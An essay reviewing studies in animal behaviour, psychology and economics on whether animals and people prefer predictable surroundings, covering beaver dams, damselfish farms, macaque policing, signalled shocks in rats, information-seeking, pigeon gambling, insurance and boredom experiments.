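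Farms can also make a reef more varied. In a marine protected area in Hawaii, Peyton, Valentino and Maruska (2014), in *Dual Roles of an Algal Farming Damselfish as a Cultivator*, found an invasive seaweed growing only inside the territories of another farming damselfish. When they tethered pieces of it to the reef, animals ate more than half of the seaweed outside the territories within an hour, while less than 5% disappeared inside them. The farms were protecting a species that grazers would otherwise have removed from the area. Because that species is invasive, the added variety doesn't necessarily mean a healthier reef.

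Other animals live on the farms. *Domestication via the commensal pathway in a fish-invertebrate mutualism* describes surveys in Belize, where swarms of tiny shrimp-like mysids accompanied about 27% of the damselfish that farmed intensively and about 4% of those that didn't.

The effect of damselfish farms on a reef also depends on how many there are. According to *Herbivorous damselfishes expand their territories after causing white scars on Porites corals*, territories cover up to 70% of the reef surface in some zones. A few patches of algal turf add a habitat to a coral reef. But where bleaching has already killed much of the coral and turf is the most common cover, more turf makes the reef more uniform and can prevent the coral from recovering.

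### Beaver dams and the scale of measurement

A beaver dam turns a stretch of stream into a pond. The deep water covers the entrance to the beavers' lodge, keeps many predators at a distance, and lets the beavers swim to trees they would otherwise have to walk to.

The pond can also even out the water supply nearby. *Beaver as Drivers of Hydrogeomorphic and Ecological Processes in a Mountain Valley*, a dissertation, examined two dams along 1.5 kilometres of the Colorado River valley over the summers of 2002 to 2005, and Westbrook, Cooper and Baker published the water measurements in 2006. The dams limited the fall in groundwater during the dry part of the summer. They also made floods spread over more of the valley floor and last longer, so some of the ground became wetter during both floods and dry periods. In England, Puttock and colleagues reported in 2021 that the flow downstream of beaver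 dams had lower peaks after storms.

A steady pond depth keeps the entrance to the beavers' lodge under water. Even if they knew exactly when the stream would run low, they would still need the pond to hide the entrance. A dam therefore buffers beavers against changes in water level, much as a heated nest buffers its occupants against changes in temperature. There is no sign that beavers value a predictable depth apart from this protection.

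Beaver dams add variety to the surrounding landscape, the opposite effect to a devil's garden. Wright, Jones and Flecker (2002), in *An ecosystem engineer, the beaver, increases species richness at the landscape scale*, measured this in a 6,142-hectare forest in the Adirondack Mountains of New York. Beavers there usually occupy a pond for less than ten years. When they leave and the dam gives way, the pond drains and becomes an open meadow or a swamp of alder bushes. These meadows can last for more than 50 years.

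Wright and colleagues compared six of these meadows and six alder swamps with four stretches of streamside forest. They matched the forest stretches to the other sites for slope, elevation and surrounding forest, and aerial photographs going back about 60 years showed no beaver activity in them. They identified the plants in 120 small plots of each habitat, all within a metre of the stream. To estimate how many species a whole streamside area would contain, they drew random samples of plots from the forest alone, from the beaver habitats alone, and from all three in proportion to how common each habitat was.

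| Average number of plant species | Forest | Beaver habitats | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one plot of half a square metre | 8.4 | 8.2 (meadow), 8.8 (alder) | not given |
| In 120 plots | 59.9 | 67.3 | 79.7 |

Beavers raised the number of plant species along the whole streamside by about a third, though they made no real difference to the number in a single plot. Only 17% of the 125 species in the survey grew both in beaver habitats and on the rest of the streamside, so a stream with both kinds of habitat has many more species than a stream with only one. Beavers had this effect even though their habitats took up just 26.7% of the length of the streams.

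The effect would probably be smaller in a landscape with other sources of open wetland. In this forest, beavers had a part in about 83% of the wetlands that the researchers could reliably identify. Beavers also prefer gentle streams with wide, flat banks, and the matching may not have removed every difference between the sites they chose and those they didn't.

Whether an animal has made its surroundings more uniform can depend on the size of the area measured, even when its own patch is completely uniform. Suppose a forest has eight equally common tree species, so that the species of a tree picked at random has an entropy of 3 bits. Ants then turn a tenth of the forest into pure stands of a ninth species. The entropy inside a stand is 0 bits, and the average over all the patches falls to 2.7 bits. But the entropy for the forest as a whole rises to about 3.17 bits, because there is now another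 species that the tree might be.

The result also depends on how much of the forest the stands cover. A few stands can make the forest more varied, but if they covered 70% of it, its overall entropy would drop to about 1.78 bits and both measurements would show a loss of variety.

How steady the surroundings are also depends on the time span considered. A beaver pond may keep the water level steady from week to week, but over a century the same stretch of stream changes from forest to pond to meadow. A devil's garden can stay much the same for hundreds of years, if the estimate of its age is right.

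Sotala's proposal should be judged by the area where the animal lives and acts. An ant colony lives inside its garden, so its surroundings are more uniform, whatever happens to the forest as a whole. Similarly, the extra species that Wright and colleagues counted across thousands of hectares don't refute the idea that each beaver family simplifies its own home. But their plots at former beaver sites had no fewer species than their forest plots, so there is no sign of simplification at the scale of a plot either.

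### Macaques that break up fights

Pigtailed macaques live in large groups and often fight. A few high-ranking animals do most of the policing, which means stepping into others' fights without taking sides. In *Policing stabilizes construction of social niches in primates*, Flack, Girvan and colleagues (2006) tested what happens to a group when these high-ranking animals are missing.

Researchers studied 84 captive macaques in an outdoor compound in the US state of Georgia. Three of the four adult males did the great majority of the policing that ended fights. They also received far more than their share of a silent, bared-teeth signal that macaques use to acknowledge another animal's power. About every two weeks for twenty weeks, on randomly chosen days, the researchers removed the three males for ten hours. After waiting two hours for the disturbance to pass, they noted every 15 minutes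 which animals were grooming, playing, sitting in contact, or sitting within arm's reach of each other. They made the same observations on days when the whole group was present.

Flack and colleagues deleted the three males from the records of ordinary days before comparing those days with the ones when the males were removed. The males had grooming partners too, so taking them away would lower the other macaques' number of partners even if none of them behaved differently. With the males absent from both sets of records, any remaining difference had to come from a change in the other macaques' behaviour.

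| Measure | Meaning | Change when the three males were really absent |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | an animal's number of partners | fell for grooming and play, with no clear change for sitting in contact or nearby |
| Reach | how many animals are within two links | fell, allowing for the number of partners |
| Assortativity | how far animals associate with others that have a similar number of partners | rose for grooming, play and sitting in contact |
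| Clustering | how often an animal's partners are also each other's partners | rose for sitting nearby, with no clear change in the other networks |

A macaque's clustering is the share of pairs among its neighbours that also sit near each other. A macaque that sits near four others has six possible pairs of neighbours, so if three of those pairs sit near each other, its clustering is 0.5. Groups with higher clustering have more cliques.

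In an earlier analysis of removals, Flack and co-workers had also found more aggression, less friendly contact and fewer reconciliations when the policers were away. Policing thus limited conflict, which let the other macaques have more partners and a wider range of them. As with the beavers, keeping one thing steady made another more varied. With policing, animals with many partners also mixed more with animals that had few, so the group was less uniform than a count of its fights would suggest.

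The evidence comes from one captive group and from the same three males each time. Flack and colleagues removed a low-ranking female as a control and found no similar effect, so losing just any animal probably wouldn't cause it. But she differed from the policers in sex and rank, so the control can't rule out that the other macaques were reacting to the absence of powerful males rather than to the loss of policing. An adult male that didn't police would have been a better comparison, but the group had only one other adult male. The researchers did check that the three weren't unusually popular grooming partners or important go-betweens, and that no other animals stepped in to police. The removals were also too short for much competition over the vacant ranks.

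The gains Flack and colleagues describe are safety and a better choice of partners. More partners help when some are unavailable or groom badly, and a macaque can safely mix widely if a policer is there to stop fights from spreading. The benefit to the policers is less obvious, since stepping in is risky. Flack (2005) and her co-authors proposed that the risk is low when most of the group agrees that an animal could win a fight involving many others. *Impartial Third-Party Interventions in Captive Chimpanzees* suggests more generally that evolution should favour ways of limiting disruption if each animal's success depends on a stable group.

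The policers could do all this without caring about prediction. The behaviour of the other macaques comes closer to what Sotala had in mind. When nobody was controlling the fights, they kept fewer partners and fewer indirect connections. Flack and colleagues interpret the drop in indirect connections as a way to stop aggression from spreading, because a macaque whose friend joins a fight may be drawn in as well. The macaques had fewer others to deal with, but they lost some grooming and play and had a narrower choice of companions.

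But the fights had become more frequent as well as harder to contain, so fear of injury is enough to explain the withdrawal. To show that unpredictability itself mattered, researchers would have to compare two groups with equally frequent and serious fights, one where fights broke out at regular times, such as at feeding, and one where they broke out at any time of day. If macaques kept fewer partners only in the second group, they would be responding to more than danger.

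## Choosing between predictable and unpredictable outcomes

Psychologists can control when a laboratory animal gets a shock or a piece of food. They can keep the number of shocks the same and change only whether the animal can tell when one is coming. If the animal still prefers one schedule to the other, predictability must be part of the reason. These experiments are the closest researchers have come to testing for a preference for predictability by itself.

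### Warnings before an electric shock

In the basic experiment, a rat gets brief, inescapable electric shocks through the floor. On one schedule a tone comes on before each shock, and on the other there is no warning. In *Choice and the dependability of stimuli that predict shock and safety*, Badia, Harsh and colleagues (1976) let rats switch from an unsignalled schedule to a signalled one. Rats usually choose the signalled schedule.

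In experiments, rats have chosen longer or stronger shocks with a warning signal over shorter or weaker ones without a signal. One rat switched to a signaled schedule on which shocks came eight times as often. When neither schedule has a signal, rats choose the one with fewer shocks, which shows that they can tell such schedules apart. Rats have also preferred predictable shocks that they couldn't control to unpredictable shocks that they could control.

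Rats could prefer shocks that come with a warning even if they don't value prediction for its own sake. One explanation, the safety signal hypothesis, is that warnings let the rat know when it is safe. Suppose five shocks come at random times in 20 minutes, each after a five-second tone. The rat has reason to be afraid for only 25 seconds and can relax for the rest. Without the tones, it has reason to be afraid for the whole 20 minutes, because a shock could come at any moment. A rival explanation, the preparatory response hypothesis, is that a warning gives the rat time to do something that makes the shock less unpleasant, such as bracing itself.

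Arabian and Desiderato (1975), in *Preference for signaled shock*, separated the safe periods from the warnings. They used 24 rats and a box with two compartments. Each 20-minute stay in a compartment included five shocks, five tones and ten minutes of light. In some compartments the shocks came only while the light was on, so darkness meant safety. In some of these, a tone came five seconds before every shock. In all other compartments, the tones were unrelated to the shocks. They then turned off the shocks, opened the partition and timed how long each rat stayed on either side. They repeated this for ten days.

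| Group | Preferred side | Other side | Time on the preferred side |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | safe periods and warnings | neither | 72% |
| B | safe periods only | neither | 82% |
| C | safe periods only | safe periods and warnings | 82% |

Group C is the most informative. Both of its compartments had safe periods, but the one with warnings was more predictable, because a rat there knew five seconds ahead that a shock was coming. The rats avoided that compartment. Arabian and Desiderato think this was because the tone itself had become frightening. A rat that tried to brace itself would also have got a shock straight afterwards, which may have made the warning worse.

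The result doesn't fit a simple version of the safety hypothesis either. On the side with warnings, the rats were also safe whenever the light was on without a tone, so that side had more identifiable safe time than the other. Arabian and Desiderato have to assume that fear of the tone outweighed this advantage. Each group had only eight rats, but the rats' weights support the idea that safe periods matter. Those in group C, which had safe periods on both sides, gained an average of 29 grams, while those in the other two groups lost about 20.

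Arabian and Desiderato describe an earlier experiment by Badia and Culbertson that supports the same conclusion. Rats could press a bar to turn on a light for three minutes, and while it was on, a tone preceded every shock. Once the rats had learned this, Badia and Culbertson changed what the bar did. Rats whose presses still produced the light kept pressing the longest, and those whose presses produced only the tone soon stopped. The rats seem to have been working for the light, which had meant that no shock was coming unless the tone sounded.

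Safety may not fully explain the preference for signalled shock, however. When researchers shortened the warning signal, the preference declined, although the rats could still identify the safe periods. The decline was small for most rats.

*Temporally Unpredictable Sounds* raises a similar objection to research on unpredictability in general.

That paper points out that most experiments have used rewards or punishments, so an unpredictable setting also lacked reliable safe periods. It reports that animals avoid unpredictable surroundings only when rewards are rare, and can prefer them when rewards are frequent. Its own experiment used neutral sounds, which pose no threat. Unpredictable timing affected how people rated unrelated pictures, but the effect depended on the context.

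### Paying to find out early

Experiments with rewards avoid the problem of fear. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, offered macaques a drink of water that could be large or small. The monkeys could choose to see a cue that showed the size in advance, but they couldn't change it. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* describes a version with three targets. The cue showed the size every time after one target, half the time after another, and never after the third. The monkeys strongly preferred the target that always led to an informative cue, and they preferred the one that sometimes did to the one that never did.

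People will give up money for the same kind of information. In *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016) ran a lottery in which people had an equal chance of winning 20 cents or nothing. People chose between two sets of cards, then watched five cards turn over, one every three seconds, while they waited for the result. In one set, a majority of black cards meant a win and a majority of red cards meant a loss. The colours in the other set had nothing to do with the result. The researchers told everyone that the outcomes were already fixed.

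The informative cards were sometimes free and sometimes cost 1, 3 or 5 cents, which came out of the prize if the person won. At the highest price, someone who chose them would win 7.5 cents on average instead of 10. People chose the cards far more than half the time when they were free and less often as the price rose, but some still chose them at 5 cents. The 40 people in the first experiment gave up an average of 2.9% of the available winnings, and another 40 people in a second experiment gave up almost the same share.

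The informative cards reduce uncertainty gradually. Before the first card, the result has an entropy of 1 bit. If every arrangement of red and black cards is equally likely, a black first card raises the chance of a win to 11 in 16, and the entropy falls to about 0.90 bits. Three black cards in a row make a win certain. With the uninformative cards, the entropy stays at 1 bit until the result appears. Bennett and colleagues compared a model in which people care only about money with one in which they also dislike time spent in uncertainty. The second model better fitted the choices of 37 of the 40 people in the first experiment, even after a penalty for its extra parameter.

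But the cards and the monkeys' cues, like the schedule of the lamp on a timer, only change what the person or monkey knows, and the rewards vary as much as before. Sotala's proposal also requires that wanting to know what will happen leads people or animals to make the world more regular, and the experiments didn't give them that option.

Dislike of uncertainty may not be the only motive. According to *Inefficient prioritization of task-relevant attributes during instrumental information demand*, people who seek information they can't use want both to reduce uncertainty early and to get good news. Someone who learns of a win 15 seconds early has 15 more seconds to enjoy it. *The modulation of savouring* uses this pleasure of anticipation to explain the monkeys' choices.

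A more recent study, *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards*, reports that people would pay an average of 1.06 cents for information about uncertain rewards, and 0.72 cents when the reward was already certain. Monkeys also gave up more for information when the reward was uncertain. The difference suggests that uncertainty matters. But people still offered about two-thirds as much when there was no uncertainty to remove, so they must have had another reason for much of the payment, such as liking the cue itself.

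Wanting information can also lead people to take more risk. *The availability of non-instrumental information increases risky decision-making* found that people choose risky options more often when they can learn the outcome early. As a result, their winnings vary more.

### Pigeons that prefer the worse gamble

In 2011, Thomas Zentall and Jessica Stagner reported a similar effect in pigeons. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* describes the experiment. A pigeon could choose between two options. On the first, it had a 20% chance of seeing a green light, after which it always got 10 pellets of food, and an 80% chance of seeing a red light, after which it got nothing. On the second, it always got three pellets. The averages are

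gamble: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2 pellets

certain option: 1 × 3 = 3 pellets

The pigeons preferred the gamble, so they gave up a third of the food they could have had. The gamble was also more variable and harder to predict at the moment of choice, with an entropy of about 0.72 bits, compared with 0 bits for the certain option.

Wanting predictability and wanting information would lead a pigeon to opposite choices here. A pigeon that dislikes uncertainty should take the three pellets, but one that enjoys finding things out might take the gamble, because the light then resolves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, while the certain option resolves none.

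A signal that announces wins seems to be essential to pigeons' preference for gambling. In *Gambling-like behavior in pigeons*, Smith, Beckmann and Zentall (2017) gave pigeons a choice between a large, unreliable reward and a smaller, certain one. One group saw a signal that announced each win before the food arrived, while the other saw a signal that carried no information. As losses became more likely, the birds without the win signal switched to the certain reward. Those with it kept choosing the gamble, even when the signal for a loss was made more noticeable.

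That last result does not fit well with the idea that pigeons want information. News of a loss is as informative as news of a win, but the birds seem to respond mainly to good news. A signal that regularly comes before food can become rewarding in itself, which psychologists call conditioned reinforcement. If a pigeon judges the gamble mostly by the green light and gives little weight to the red one, it is in effect comparing 10 pellets with three.

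*Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information* examines both explanations in rats, which also prefer an informative option to an equally rewarding uninformative one. It objects to calling such choices "suboptimal", because that implies that the underlying mechanism would harm an animal in the wild. A pigeon in the laboratory has to sit through the red light, but a wild animal that sees a bad sign can often stop waiting and look for food elsewhere, so a preference for informative places may usually help it.

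People vary in how much they behave like the pigeons. *Human Choice Predicted by Obtained Reinforcers, Not by Reinforcement Predictors* describes a video game in which players chose between two planetary systems and tried to kill as many enemy generals as possible. One system gave signals that predicted the number of kills but produced fewer kills overall. Players who said they gambled chose that system 56.5% of the time, compared with 23% for those who said they didn't.

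### Variable amounts and variable delays

Like pigeons, some other animals choose variable food. Bateson (2002) gives the example of an animal choosing between three seeds every time and an even chance of none or six. Both options average three seeds, yet most animals prefer one or the other.

A hungry animal can do better by choosing the more variable option. Suppose a small bird has time to visit one more feeding site before dark. One site always provides three seeds, while the other provides six or none with equal probability. If the bird needs four seeds to survive the night, it should choose the variable site, which gives it an even chance of living, because it would die with only three. If it needs only two, it should choose the certain three, because it would starve half the time at the variable site. Biologists call this the energy budget rule. It explains the bird's choice by its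 chance of survival, without assuming that the bird prefers predictability or variability for its own sake.

Whether animals prefer predictable outcomes also depends on what varies. Many experiments on insects, fish, birds and mammals suggest that animals usually avoid variability in the amount of food but favour it in the delay before food arrives. Kacelnik and Bateson (1996) reviewed many of these experiments in *Risky Theories*. A later summary, *The emergence of variance-sensitivity with successful decision rules*, reports the same pattern for amounts, with a few exceptions in monkeys. If animals preferred predictability in general, they should avoid both kinds of variability.

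One possible reason for the preference for variable delays is the way animals average. Suppose a bird waits either 3 or 18 seconds for each item of food, equally often. The average wait is 10.5 seconds. But if the bird works out a rate of return for each item separately and then averages the rates, it gets

½ × (1/3 + 1/18) ≈ 0.194 items per second

which is the same as one item every 5.1 seconds. A bird that averages in this way will prefer the variable option to any fixed delay longer than 5.1 seconds, because the quick items raise the average rate by more than the slow ones lower it.

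In all these experiments, the variable option is usually also unpredictable. Bateson and Kacelnik (1997), in *Starlings' preferences for predictable and unpredictable delays to food*, separated variability from unpredictability. Twelve starlings chose between a fixed option and a variable one, and each choice committed the bird to a series of six waits for food. In the variable option, each wait was 3 or 18 seconds. For six birds, the waits alternated, starting with a short one. For the other six, the first wait was short and the rest came in an unpredictable order, so the total could be anything from 33 to 93 seconds. The average total was 63 seconds for both groups.

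The starlings with alternating waits learned the pattern. They pecked fast after three seconds when food was due then, and mostly held back when the wait would be long. On an index from 0 (learned nothing about the order) to 1 (learned it perfectly), these birds averaged 0.77. The others averaged 0.03, since they had no order to learn.

Bateson and Kacelnik then adjusted the fixed delay until each bird chose the two options equally often. Birds that cared only about the average wait would do so at 10.5 seconds. On average, the birds with alternating waits did so at about 8 seconds and those with unpredictable waits at about 5.5 seconds. Both groups therefore tended to favour variable waits, and the preference was stronger when the waits were unpredictable. When the researchers doubled the size of each reward, the birds' behaviour became more varied and the difference between the groups was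 no longer statistically clear. The larger rewards also didn't make the birds more cautious, contrary to what the energy budget rule would suggest.

The starlings may have preferred the unpredictable series because of when the food arrived, rather than because they like unpredictability. Bateson and Kacelnik suggest that the birds measure every wait from the moment of choice, so food that arrives early in the series counts for more. The second wait was always long in the alternating series but short half the time in the unpredictable one, and that alone would make the unpredictable series more attractive. With only six birds in each group, the experiment is too small to be conclusive, but it provides no evidence that starlings will give up anything for a regular schedule that they have plainly learned.

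### Insurance, the status quo and unknown odds

Sotala's human examples included insurance, dislike of change and dislike of ambiguity. Each can occur without any taste for predictability.

Take a person with wealth of 100 who has a one-in-ten chance of losing 50. The expected loss is 5. Suppose the benefit this person gets from wealth grows with its logarithm, so that going from 50 to 100 helps as much as going from 100 to 200. Without insurance, the expected benefit is

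0.9 × ln 100 + 0.1 × ln 50 ≈ ln 93.3

The person values this gamble the same as having 93.3 for certain, so they should pay up to about 6.7 for full insurance, which is 1.7 more than the expected loss. They should pay the extra only because each unit of money matters more to someone who has less of it.

Suppose someone instead offers the same person a perfect forecast that reveals today whether the loss is coming, but the person can't prevent the loss, save for it or change any other plan. The forecast removes all the uncertainty, about 0.47 bits, but leaves the person with 50 just as often as before. If only wealth matters to them, they should pay nothing for it. Buying insurance is therefore poor evidence of a taste for predictability, much weaker than buying a useless forecast would be.

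Insurance does make customers' finances steadier without making the insurer's equally unsteady. If an insurer covers 10,000 such people and their losses are independent, it can expect to pay out 50,000 in total, and in about two years out of three the actual total will be within 3% of that. Losses are as frequent as before, but the insurer faces far less uncertainty per customer than each customer did alone. This stops working if a single flood can hit all the customers, because their losses are then no longer independent.

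People don't always take the sure option. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the psychologists who developed prospect theory, found that many people prefer a sure gain to a gamble with the same average payoff, but prefer a gamble to a sure loss when the average loss is the same. Someone who wanted predictability in general would choose the sure option in both cases.

Status quo bias is the tendency to keep what one already has, even when switching is easy. Prospect theory can explain it without uncertainty, through loss aversion, which means that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Suppose two tenants know everything about each other's flats, and one flat is better by 10 points for light while the other is better by 8 points for quiet. If losses count double, the tenant in the quiet flat would gain 10 points and lose 16 by moving to the light one, so they stay. The tenant in the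 light flat would gain 8 and lose 20 by moving to the quiet one, so they stay too.

People often know their present situation better than the alternatives, so staying is also the more predictable choice. A better test is one where the status quo is the unpredictable option, such as a mortgage whose payments rise and fall with interest rates. A borrower who wants predictable payments should be willing to switch to a fixed rate, while one who simply favours the status quo will keep the variable rate.

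Ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the odds, seems closer to what Sotala had in mind, but it is not necessarily a preference for more predictable outcomes. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A person names a colour, draws one ball and wins a prize if the colour matches. Many people prefer the urn with known proportions. But for someone who has no reason to think either colour more common in the second urn, the two draws are equally predictable, each with an entropy of 1 bit and a one-half chance of winning.

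Over several draws, the unknown urn is easier to predict. Suppose every number of red balls from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and the person puts each ball back after drawing it. If the first ball is red, the chance that the next one is red rises to 67%, because a red ball is evidence that the urn contains many of them. With the known urn, the chance stays at 50% however many balls the person draws. Someone who wants to get better at predicting therefore has a reason to choose the unknown urn. People who avoid it may suspect a trick, or may worry about feeling foolish if they lose a bet on odds they didn't know.

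### An experiment that could separate the motives

As in the commuter example, a test has to keep risk aversion from affecting the choice. Here, that means making the payoffs the same for the predictable and unpredictable options. The card lottery did this, but it let people buy knowledge rather than make the world more regular.

Suppose volunteers instead get 20 euros on ten out of 20 days and nothing on the other ten. The payments total 200 euros and go into an account that the volunteers can't touch until the end. They can have the paid and unpaid days in a shuffled order or pay a small fee to make them alternate. There are 184,756 possible orders, so the shuffled one starts with about 17.5 bits of uncertainty. The alternating one has none once the volunteers know how it starts. Risk aversion wouldn't explain paying the fee, because the total is certain and they can't spend the money sooner,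 so volunteers who pay are giving up money for a more predictable sequence.

Two further conditions would help show why the volunteers pay for the alternating order. In the first, they get a complete list of the shuffled payments in advance. If they then stop paying for the alternating order, they wanted to know what was coming. If they still pay, they may want a pattern that is simple to remember, which is closer to literal simplifying than a desire for predictability is. In the second condition, they can pay to swap the alternating payments for 10 euros every day. Both sequences are perfectly predictable and have the same total, so anyone who pays for the swap dislikes variability itself.

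The experiment would also have to let volunteers pay to have a regular sequence shuffled. Some might do so because a surprise each morning is less boring than a timetable, and the experiment would miss that preference if volunteers could only pay for regularity.

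## Seeking variety and being unpredictable

Many animals and people in a bare cage or an empty room will work or put up with discomfort for a change, even though those surroundings are very predictable. This suggests that knowing what comes next is not what they want above all. Some animals and people also act unpredictably, as a hare does when it zigzags away from a dog.

### Working for something to see

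In 1953, the psychologist Robert Butler put rhesus monkeys in a closed box with two small doors, marked with cards of different colours. A monkey that pushed the door with the right card got a brief look at the laboratory outside, and the monkeys learned which colour to push with no other reward. *Visual exploration as reinforcement of conditioned bar-pressing responses of monkeys* (Moon, 1961) used the same kind of reward for pressing a bar. According to Macmillan's *Brain Maintenance*, a textbook figure based on a 1954 paper by Butler and Harry Harlow, a toy train attracted monkeys more than a bowl of fruit did.

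Mice will work for as little as a dim light. Kish (1952), in *The conditioning of a lever touching response in the albino mouse*, used one to reward mice for touching a lever. In a 1955 paper, he reported that mice in a dark box touched the lever more often once each touch turned the light on. After a few touches, a mouse has little left to learn about what the lever does, so it may be working for the light itself or for the ability to switch it on. But the light also makes the box easier to inspect, so the mouse may be learning about its surroundings.

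Humphrey (1972), who studied what rhesus monkeys prefer to look at, pointed out that a preference alone doesn't show why an animal has it. A monkey might watch a train out of interest or because moving things are pleasant to watch. Interest should fade as the train becomes familiar, while pleasure might not.

In a study published in 1954, the psychologists Bexton, Heron and Scott at McGill University in Montreal paid male students to lie on a bed in a small, lit room. Goggles let in only blurred light, and gloves and cuffs dulled the students' sense of touch. *Twilight of the Brain*, a *Time* article written during the study, reported that some students gave up their $20 wage after one day, while others lasted six. Many hallucinated. Donald Hebb, who led the laboratory, later wrote that one student kept asking for a recorded talk for six-year-olds about the dangers of alcohol.

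These students gave up money to leave a room that was predictable but also gave them almost nothing to see or touch. Once the hallucinations began, a student couldn't even predict what he would see next. The repeated talk also suggests that students wanted stimulation even when they knew exactly what was coming. A better test of predictability would give people plenty to see and hear, but in the same order every day.

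### Mink in bare cages

Meagher and Mason (2012), in *Environmental Enrichment Reduces Signs of Boredom in Caged Mink*, asked whether animals in bare cages are bored, apathetic or unable to enjoy things. They reasoned that a bored animal would show more interest in everything, including unpleasant things, that an apathetic animal would show less interest in everything, and that an animal that was only unable to enjoy things would show less interest in rewards.

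Meagher and Mason kept 16 mink in plain wire cages with a nest box for about seven months. Another 13 had the same kind of cage plus access to a larger one with running water, shelves and objects such as rubber dog toys. The researchers then presented the mink with ten things, one at a time, for five minutes each. These included a moving toothbrush (which mink like to chase), a scented candle, a puff of air, and a glove that the mink associated with being handled.

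The mink from bare cages touched all types of object sooner, including the unpleasant ones, and spent more time touching them overall. The extra time was clearest for objects with no obvious meaning for a mink, such as the candle. These mink also ate more treats, though they were apparently no hungrier. The difference in treats eaten was no longer statistically clear after correcting for the number of tests. The two groups showed similar numbers of signs of fear, so the mink from bare cages weren't simply bolder.

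Boredom fits these results better than apathy does, but other explanations are possible. The mink in the richer cages got a new object every month, so another may have seemed less novel. They also had more to do elsewhere, and sometimes had to return from the larger cage to be tested. *Early-life enrichment in American mink (Neogale vison)* notes that enriched mink have sometimes been more exploratory or curious, which is the opposite result. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* accepts that enrichment affects signs of boredom, but says more research is needed on whether it affects all mink the same way.

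A place may be boring because of what there is to do there, rather than because it is predictable. *The Boredom-ADHD Nexus* defines boredom as an unpleasant state that arises when the available activities don't offer enough interest, stimulation or value. How boring a task is also seems to depend on the alternatives. In a laboratory experiment described in *Too hard, too easy, or just right?*, people found an easy adding task less boring when the alternative was doing nothing than when it was a harder adding task, though there was no such difference in an online version.

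### Electric shocks in an empty room

Wilson, Reinhard and colleagues (2014), in *Just think*, asked people to sit alone for 15 minutes and entertain themselves with their thoughts. Each had felt an electric shock beforehand and could press a button to get it again. Among the 42 people who had said they would pay to avoid another shock, 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women shocked themselves at least once. One man did it 190 times. Wilson and colleagues concluded that many people found being alone with their thoughts so unpleasant that they preferred a shock.

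Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014), in *Is thinking really aversive?*, disagreed. They pointed out that 57% of the 42 participants never pressed the button and only 17% pressed it more than twice. On average, people had rated the shock 4.12 on a scale where 5 was neutral, so it was only slightly unpleasant. They also described the thinking period as somewhat enjoyable. When asked why, 14 of the 18 who had pressed the button mentioned curiosity or interest, and four mentioned boredom.

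In a reply titled *Would you fund this movie?*, Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) objected that everyone already knew what the shock felt like. But one participant had wanted to see whether the second shock would hurt as much as the first, which they couldn't learn from the first shock alone. Wilson and colleagues also noted that people had rated the whole period, including any shocks, so a shock that relieved boredom could have raised the rating.

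In *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, Eder, Maas and colleagues (2022) tested the explanations by changing what people could press. They first adjusted the familiar shock to be slightly painful for each person.

| Experiment | Choices | People | Gave themselves a shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | familiar, weaker, stronger or random shock | 70 | 88.6% |
| 2 | the same, after trying every button | 59 | 79.7% |
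| 3 | no shock, or a mild, medium or strong one | 34 | 88.2% |
| 4 | one shock button, with or without help in thinking of something | 91 | 59.3% |

People probably didn't shock themselves mainly to escape their thoughts. Many pressed the buttons for stronger shocks as well, though the weakest shock or the button that did nothing should have been enough for people who only wanted a distraction. In the fourth experiment, people enjoyed the period more when prompted to think pleasant thoughts than unpleasant ones, but there was no clear difference in how many shocked themselves.

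Eder and colleagues favour curiosity and excitement as explanations. They argue that fewer people shocked themselves in the second experiment because trying every button in advance had satisfied some of their curiosity. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because their test appears to treat the 88.6% from the first experiment as exact, when it is an estimate from 70 people. If both percentages are treated as estimates, a drop at least this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time, not the 2.6% they report. The median number of shocks also rose, from 10 to 22.

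People in these experiments also showed no special liking for unpredictability, since they pressed the random button no more often than the others. In an earlier study that Eder and colleagues describe, however, people with spare time more often clicked prank pens that might shock them than pens that certainly would or certainly wouldn't. Clicking an uncertain pen reveals whether it gives a shock, so they may have clicked out of the same wish to find out that people showed in the card lottery.

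### What holds infants' attention

Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, measured how predictable events had to be to keep infants watching. They showed 42 infants, aged seven or eight months, cartoon boxes that opened every two seconds. The chance of seeing a toy inside, such as a fire engine, ranged across boxes from zero (after the first opening) to 100%. The sequence ended when the infant looked away for more than a second.

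Kidd and colleagues used a simple model to estimate how surprising each event would be to someone who had watched the sequence from the start. In effect, the model adds one imaginary sighting of each possible event to the real ones, so that nothing is ever impossible:

P(event) = (times it has happened + 1) / (events so far + number of possible events)

surprise = −log₂ P(event)

Suppose the toy has appeared in each of the first four openings. The chance that it appears again is (4 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 5 in 6, so another appearance has a surprise of only 0.26 bits. An empty box has a chance of 1 in 6 and a surprise of about 2.58 bits.

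Infants were most likely to look away from events with very low or very high surprise, and least likely at about 1.25 bits of surprise, which corresponds to a probability of about 42%. A toy that had appeared on two of the first five openings would be close to this, since its chance of appearing next is 3 in 7.

The effect in this experiment was small and only just statistically significant. After allowing for other influences, each one-unit increase in the squared distance from average surprise raised the chance of looking away by about 5%. In a second experiment, another 30 infants saw three boxes at a time, each with its own toy. The increase was about 31%, or 43% after also adjusting for which toy had just appeared.

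Neither analysis allowed for differences between individual infants. If some infants avoided predictable events and others avoided surprising ones, the average could show both effects even though no infant preferred moderately predictable events. The same researchers reported in 2014 that the pattern held within individual infants. They also found it with sequences of sounds, and in 2022 Kidd and other colleagues reported a similar pattern in macaques. Results from other laboratories are more mixed, partly because those laboratories measure different things.

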